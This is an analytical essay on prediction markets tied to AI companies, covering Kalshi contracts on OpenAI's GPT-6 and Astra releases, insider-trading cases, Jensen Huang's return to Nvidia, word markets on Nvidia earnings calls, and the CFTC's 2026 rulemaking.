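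A company can announce a model long before releasing it, so the prices of contracts on when a model is "revealed" and when it is "released" aren't directly comparable. If OpenAI had shown GPT-5 on stage in December 2024 and opened it to users in January, a contract on it being revealed in 2024 would have paid out, but one on it being released that year would not. OpenAI neither revealed nor released GPT-5 in 2024.

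By September 2026 the name of a model had become something traders could bet on almost by itself. Kalshi's GPT-6 contracts required "a model called GPT-6 or greater". Its Astra contracts paid on any public release of the model that OpenAI had disclosed on 1 August, whatever its commercial name. "GPT-6 Astra" would satisfy both, while "Astra" or "GPT-5.7" would satisfy only the second. On the afternoon of 2 September, the midpoints for release before 1 October were 88 cents for GPT-6 and 98.5 for Astra. Unless OpenAI released some other GPT-6 first, the chance that Astra would carry the number was

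88 / 98.5 = 89%

The two September deadlines, which were two days apart, give the same figure.

That 89% price was only a few hours old. Bids for "GPT-6 before 1 October" ranged from 42 to 49 cents on 1 September, and the contract traded at 61 cents at 4 a.m. the next day. By 11 a.m. it had traded as low as 17 cents, while the nearest Astra contracts stayed at 93 or above. It then jumped to between 83 and 85 cents in the ten minutes or so before 12:30 p.m. Traders exchanged 22,795 of these contracts between noon and 1 p.m. Open interest fell from about 86,000 to 80,000, so some of the buyers were closing out bets on No.

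Hari found no statement from OpenAI that explained the jump. According to the latest reporting on the name, from late July, the company hadn't decided. He had also asked six AI models to estimate the chance that the name would be GPT-6, using the rules and the public record but no prices. Their median estimate was 39%. Their answers mentioned that OpenAI's posts used only the name "Astra", and that its two previous flagship releases had been called GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

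OpenAI did use the number. Its November 2026 announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new models with an earlier GPT-6 Astra. The traders' 89% forecast for the name has a Brier score of 0.01, and the AI models' 39% has a score of 0.37. One outcome isn't enough to tell which method is better, and at 11 a.m. that day the traders would have scored worse than the AI models. The lunchtime buyers may have guessed well or followed a rumour, and some may have known the name in advance.

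### Traders who know the date

OpenAI's staff knew GPT-5's release date before the public did. Some journalists probably did too, since Goldman reports that Altman briefed them the day before the launch. Suppose a contract stands at 40 cents, and an employee who knows the launch is on Thursday buys until the price reaches 80. Everyone who reads the price now has a better forecast, but the people who sold to her lose money because she already knew the answer. If this happens often, market makers will protect themselves with wider spreads or smaller offers, and prices will become less precise for everyone else.

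The economist who built the theory behind these markets sees insider trading as "the whole point", according to an April 2026 headline on Fortune's *Predictions* page. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Kalshi and Polymarket had courted people with inside information, saying that those people's bets were a "signal".

Kalshi's rules nevertheless forbid it. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* reproduces two bans that apply to an AI market. Employees of a Source Agency may not trade, and neither may anyone who holds material non-public information (undisclosed facts that bear on the outcome). OpenAI is the Source Agency for its own releases, so the first ban covers all its staff in those markets, whether or not they know the date. In a market that settles on the Arena leaderboard, the Source Agency is Arena, so an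 OpenAI engineer who trades there breaks the rules only if she has such information.

Kalshi also capped each member's possible loss on its GPT-4.5 contract at $25,000. With that much, an insider could buy about 33,300 contracts at 75 cents and gain about $8,300. At 10 cents, the insider could buy 250,000 and gain $225,000, but only if enough people were willing to sell, and the GPT-4.5 market was too small for anyone to trade on that scale.

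The known cases of suspected insider trading at AI companies mostly involve Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a February 2026 Wired report that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. The company didn't disclose the person's name or trades. Wired also described 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket wallets, some of them on GPT-5's release date. Suspicious timing doesn't prove that a trader had inside information, but these positions are the best available evidence that some traders may have bet on the date before OpenAI hinted at it.

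In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, with insider trading. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million using Google's internal data. The allegations concern Google's "Year in Search" rankings, not the release of a model. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) advises companies to also treat product launches as confidential information that staff may not bet on.

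Kalshi's first public insider cases came on 25 February 2026. It suspended Artem Kaptur, an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, over trades he had made in August and September 2025. CoinGape's *Prediction Market News* reports that he had to give up his profits and pay a $20,000 penalty, and that Kalshi was looking into 200 other cases. In April, according to the law firm Lowenstein, Kalshi disciplined three political candidates who had bet on their own campaigns. Law360's *Kalshi Says Gov't Employee Traded On Trump Speeches* describes a July case in which Kalshi reported suspicious trades by a federal teleprompter operator, who appeared to have made about $90,000 on President Trump's speeches. None of these people worked for an AI company.

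In June Kalshi also announced that users would have to verify their employer before trading in certain markets, according to Law360's *Kalshi To Start Requiring Employer Info For Certain Markets*. That would help Kalshi exclude OpenAI's staff from markets on OpenAI's releases, but not friends who had learned a release date from them.

### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

Market prices can also fail to predict a decision that a few people are about to make. On Monday 23 November 2026, the board of the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang's odds of returning at 11%*, reports that his chance on Polymarket was about 11% on Sunday evening, behind the Nvidia executive Ian Buck at 13%. It had risen to 19% by early Monday and jumped to 97% when Nvidia confirmed his return. On Kalshi, it rose from about 16% before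 the announcement to nearly 100% within minutes. Trading volume had reached more than $11 million on the Polymarket contract and nearly $100,000 on Kalshi's.

Neither the $11 million nor any insider trading had made Huang the favourite by Sunday evening, though events priced at 11% do sometimes happen. Traders could follow OpenAI's hints about GPT-5, but the Nvidia price moved most after the company confirmed its decision.

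Kalshi also had a market on whether Trump would publicly call for Huang's reinstatement by a given deadline. "Before December" stood at 20% and "before January" at 38%, which implied an 18% chance that he would first do so in December. Trump made the call on Truth Social that Sunday night. The prices rose to 74% and 83%, although a call in November satisfied both deadlines. The gap presumably remained because some traders doubted that Kalshi would count the post, and the later deadline gave Trump more time to make another. Kalshi counted it, and both contracts paid.

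## Markets on the words said on Nvidia's earnings calls

Kalshi's mention markets, on whether someone will say a given word, cover the earnings calls of many companies, including Nvidia. On Nvidia's calls, finance chief Colette Kress reads out the quarter's results, chief executive Jensen Huang usually adds remarks, and both then answer questions from bank analysts. Each word is a separate strike, and speakers can use several of the words on one call, so the prices don't have to add up to 100%.

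### Which words count

Kalshi's *What will NVIDIA say on their next earnings call?* gives the rules as they stood in April 2025. A contract on "H100", the name of an Nvidia chip, pays $1 if any company representative says it for any reason in the prepared remarks or the question session. If Nvidia cancels the call, every contract settles No.

By August, the rules quoted by Barchart (2025) also counted words said by the call's operator, who introduces the analysts. On the August call, the operator announced a question from "Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley", and neither Kress nor Huang named the bank, so a contract on "Morgan Stanley" would have paid out based on the operator's words alone.

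Words said by analysts don't count on Kalshi. In August, an analyst asked Huang about competition from Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips. Huang gave a long answer without using the name, so "Broadcom" would have settled No. Accrue's *What will be said during Nvidia Q2 2025 earnings call?* gives the rules for another market on the same call, where a word counts no matter who says it. "Broadcom" would have settled Yes there.

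Kalshi accepts plurals and possessives but no other inflections, so "Blackwells" counts as "Blackwell", but "scaling" doesn't count as "scale". A compound written with a space counts, while a hyphenated or single-word compound does not. Three phrases from the August call show how this works:

- Huang said "H100s are sold out". The plural counts as "H100".
- Kress spoke of "Hopper 100" shipments. Hopper is the chip generation that the H stands for, and she almost certainly meant the H100, but the exact term is missing, so this shouldn't count.
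- Huang described a "super-factory" made of several data centres. The hyphen rules it out for a contract on "factory", although "AI factory", which he also said, would count.

Kalshi settles these contracts from the audio, which doesn't show whether a term is hyphenated. If the company hasn't published a transcript, Kalshi uses the most commonly accepted spelling. But a transcript doesn't always settle the spelling. NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the transcript of the May call (Nvidia's financial year runs ahead of the calendar), has both "super-agents" and "super agents" in one of Huang's sentences. It also has Kress talking about "AR workloads" and "relink Fusion", where she evidently said "AI workloads" and "NVLink Fusion". Errors like these are a good reason to prefer the audio.

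### The calls of May, August and November 2025

In April, about five weeks before the May call, Kalshi showed a 55% chance that Nvidia would say "H100", 26% for "DGX Cloud" (Nvidia's service for renting AI computers) and 25% for "Mellanox" (a networking company that Nvidia had bought five years earlier). These chances add up to 1.06, so the prices implied that Nvidia would say roughly one of the three terms.

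Only one of the three terms came up on the 28 May call: Kress said "H100" once, and nobody said "DGX Cloud" or "Mellanox". Kress and Huang mentioned the DGX Spark and the DGX Station, but those are desktop computers, and the contract required the exact phrase "DGX Cloud". The three prices have a good average Brier score, 0.11, but with only three terms that could easily be luck.

Kress said "H100" while explaining that over 99% of the data-centre revenue Nvidia had billed to Singapore came from orders by customers based in the United States. The people who had bet on the word won because of this mention. Huang never said it, so a contract limited to his words would have settled No.

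Barchart's figures for the August market show "Blackwell", the chip generation after Hopper, at 100% on two successive days. Nobody could have bought at that price, but at the 99-cent maximum, a buyer of 100 contracts would have paid $99 plus 7 cents in fees and gained 93 cents. According to NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress and Huang both said "Blackwell" many times on 27 August. Huang also said "Mellanox", but this was three months too late for contracts bought in April to pay out. An analyst had asked about Nvidia's networking products, and Huang cited the purchase of Mellanox as evidence of networking's importance.

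Quiver Quantitative (2025) reported that the odds of "Trump" being said on the November call had fallen from 8% to 1% in a day. NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) confirms that nobody said the name on 19 November. The 8% was a reasonable forecast, but the 1% may reflect traders listening to the call rather than forecasting it, since Quiver Quantitative doesn't say whether the call had already started.

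The three transcripts give these counts for company speakers:

| Word | 28 May | 27 August | 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | Kress and Huang, many times | Kress and Huang, many times | Kress and Huang, many times |
| H100 | Kress, once | Kress, three times; Huang, once | Nobody |
| Mellanox | Nobody | Huang, once | Nobody |
| DGX Cloud | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Trump | Huang, four times | Nobody | Nobody |

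Past calls are a starting point for pricing a word, but they can mislead. Someone who looked only at the May call would have given "Trump" a much higher chance than 8% in November.

### What a word reveals about AI

A high price on "Blackwell" was almost uninformative, because Kress could hardly have presented the results without mentioning Blackwell chips. They had accounted for nearly 70% of Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue in the quarter reported in May.

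"H100" was less certain to be said, and the reason for mentioning it changed from call to call. In May it appeared in the note on Singapore. In August Kress said Nvidia's newer GB300 systems could train models seven times faster than the H100, and Huang mentioned the H100 to show how strong demand was. Nobody said it in November, although the Hopper generation still brought in about $2 billion that quarter. A contract on "H100" would have paid the same dollar for any of these mentions, so its price couldn't show whether traders expected faster chips, strong sales or a remark about invoices.

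Nvidia's use of the word "Trump" followed its political interests. In May Huang praised the president for rescinding the "AI diffusion rule", which would have restricted exports of AI chips, and for his plans to bring manufacturing back to America. In August and November the company still discussed lost sales in China, but without naming him. A correct prediction would have reflected some understanding of how Nvidia deals with the US government rather than of the state of the technology.

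Product names are more useful, because a rising price on a chip's name before the chip is public could suggest that traders expect Nvidia to start talking about it. But Nvidia may choose to discuss a new chip somewhere other than an earnings call. When an analyst asked in August how much better Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, would be, Huang said he would "save it for GTC", Nvidia's developer conference.

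A word Huang says in a GTC keynote doesn't count towards a contract on an earnings call. Kress had told investors that his autumn keynote would be on 28 October. On 29 October, Kalshi opened its market on the November call, so his keynote announcements could only help traders guess what Nvidia would repeat three weeks later. A keynote contract is also closer to a bet on Huang alone, because Kress reads most of the prepared figures on earnings calls and says many of the product names.

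### The money behind a word

Kalshi's page for the May call showed $81,182 in volume by April. Barchart, using Quiver Quantitative's data, reported 23,334 contracts for the August market, and Quiver reported 62,947 for November. These later figures may cover less than the May figure, because Kalshi lists volume separately for each word or phrase and neither Barchart nor Quiver says whether it added those volumes together. If the November figure is for "Trump" alone, and all those contracts traded at 8 cents or less, Yes buyers spent at most about $5,000.

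The 24 hours before the count accounted for 85% of the contracts traded in the August market and 90% in the November market. About 3,500 contracts were traded in the earlier weeks of the August market, which had opened on 16 July, and about 6,100 in the earlier weeks of the November market. A price quoted two weeks before a call can therefore be based on very few trades. Even at their busiest, the two markets had about a tenth of the daily volume of Kalshi's leading contracts on Federal Reserve interest rates.

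Open interest was 23,286 contracts in August and 29,816 in November, so traders had roughly $23,000 and $30,000 at stake. The August figure almost equals the volume, which means that hardly anyone had bought a contract and resold it before the count.

Both articles also report "overall liquidity", at 1,268,401 contracts for August and 1,316,093 for November. Those numbers are implausibly large next to the open interest. Kalshi defines "liquidity" in its documentation for programmers as the value of current offers in cents. The figures probably came from that field and were mislabelled as contracts, in which case the standing offers were worth about $12,700 in August and $13,200 in November. The definition doesn't exclude offers far from the latest price, so the amount someone could have traded without moving the price was probably much smaller.

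On the April page, Kalshi displayed 55% for "H100", but its order form quoted 65 cents to buy Yes. With the fee, 100 contracts would have cost $66.60. Someone who put the chance at 60% would therefore have expected to lose money by buying, even though their estimate was higher than the displayed 55%.

### Brian Armstrong reads out the words

Near the end of the crypto exchange Coinbase's earnings call on 30 October 2025, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the bets on what the company would say. He then read out the words that no one had said yet: Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3. The markets on the call were worth about $84,000.

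Under rules like those for Nvidia, a word read from a list counts the same as one used in a sentence. Anyone holding Yes on a word Armstrong read out won, and anyone holding No lost, however well they had judged what Coinbase would discuss. He could do this without owning any contracts, so Kalshi's ban on trading by a company's employees would not have stopped him.

An executive who wanted to profit would have an easier job than someone leaking a release date, because she could choose the outcome herself. Her main limit would be the size of the market. A thousand "H100" contracts at April's price of 65 cents would have gained her about $334 after fees. That is a trivial sum for a finance chief, but it might tempt someone who helps draft the remarks. Kress's sentence about Singapore was in her prepared statement, so anyone who had seen the draft could have known how "H100" was likely to settle.

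### The argument before the CFTC

The Coinbase call became evidence in a dispute over whether exchanges should be able to list mention markets. The CFTC withdrew an earlier proposal on event contracts in February 2026 and asked for comments on prediction markets in March. It published a new proposal on 12 June, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection with the Special Rule*. The "special rule" lets the CFTC ban event contracts that involve gaming, war, terrorism, assassination or crime if it finds them contrary to the public interest.

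The proposal would have the CFTC judge such contracts one at a time. According to freewritings.law's *Sports Speculation and the Public Interest* (2026), the agency would consider how much a contract's price adds to public information, how easily someone could manipulate or leak the outcome, and whether the exchange can police the trading. The outcomes of mention markets look easy to manipulate or leak. But the proposal defines gaming as an activity with rules that people typically take part in for recreation or to entertain others, and whose outcomes depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. An earnings call hardly fits this definition, so markets on Nvidia's words would probably not face this review.

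CME Group, which runs some of the largest American futures exchanges, argues that the CFTC should have stopped mention markets earlier, according to the summary of its letter in *Taking Stock Of The Prediction Markets Rules Comments* (Smiley, 2026). An exchange can list an event contract as a swap, the legal category these contracts fall under, only if the event has a financial, economic or commercial consequence and the parties to the contract can't control it. CME says a speaker who might trade on her own words controls the event completely, and it cites Armstrong as someone who has already used that control. It also asks what economic consequence a word on a podcast could have. Separately, exchanges may not list contracts that are "readily susceptible" to manipulation.

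CME competes with Kalshi in prediction markets, so it has an interest in stricter rules, but its point about control is still hard to answer. Kalshi can reply that its rules forbid the speaker to trade, so she is not a party to the contract. This defense works only if Kalshi can detect trades by her friends and colleagues, and it doesn't stop a speaker from saying the word for fun. The point about economic consequences is weaker for Nvidia than for a podcast, since the company's remarks on chip sales and export controls matter to investors. But the contract pays only on whether the word is said, as the Singapore note showed.

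Breen's *Kalshi, Polymarket and Other Exchanges Push CFTC for Clearer Event Contract Rules* quotes a separate filing in which Kalshi defended mention markets as "legitimate, economically meaningful, and regulatorily orthodox". In its main letter, Kalshi supported the June proposal, including the CFTC's view that it can't ban a whole class of contracts in advance. CME believes the CFTC can. If Kalshi is right, the CFTC would have to make its case contract by contract, and Kalshi can list a new word for every call.

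Comments closed on 27 July 2026. On 24 July, the CFTC issued a memo on another of CME's complaints, that exchanges use a single template to certify hundreds of contracts with only a general description. Markets Media's *CFTC Consults on Proposed Rules for Event Contracts* reports that the June proposal covers only one part of the March consultation and that more rules may follow, so the CFTC could still address mention markets separately.
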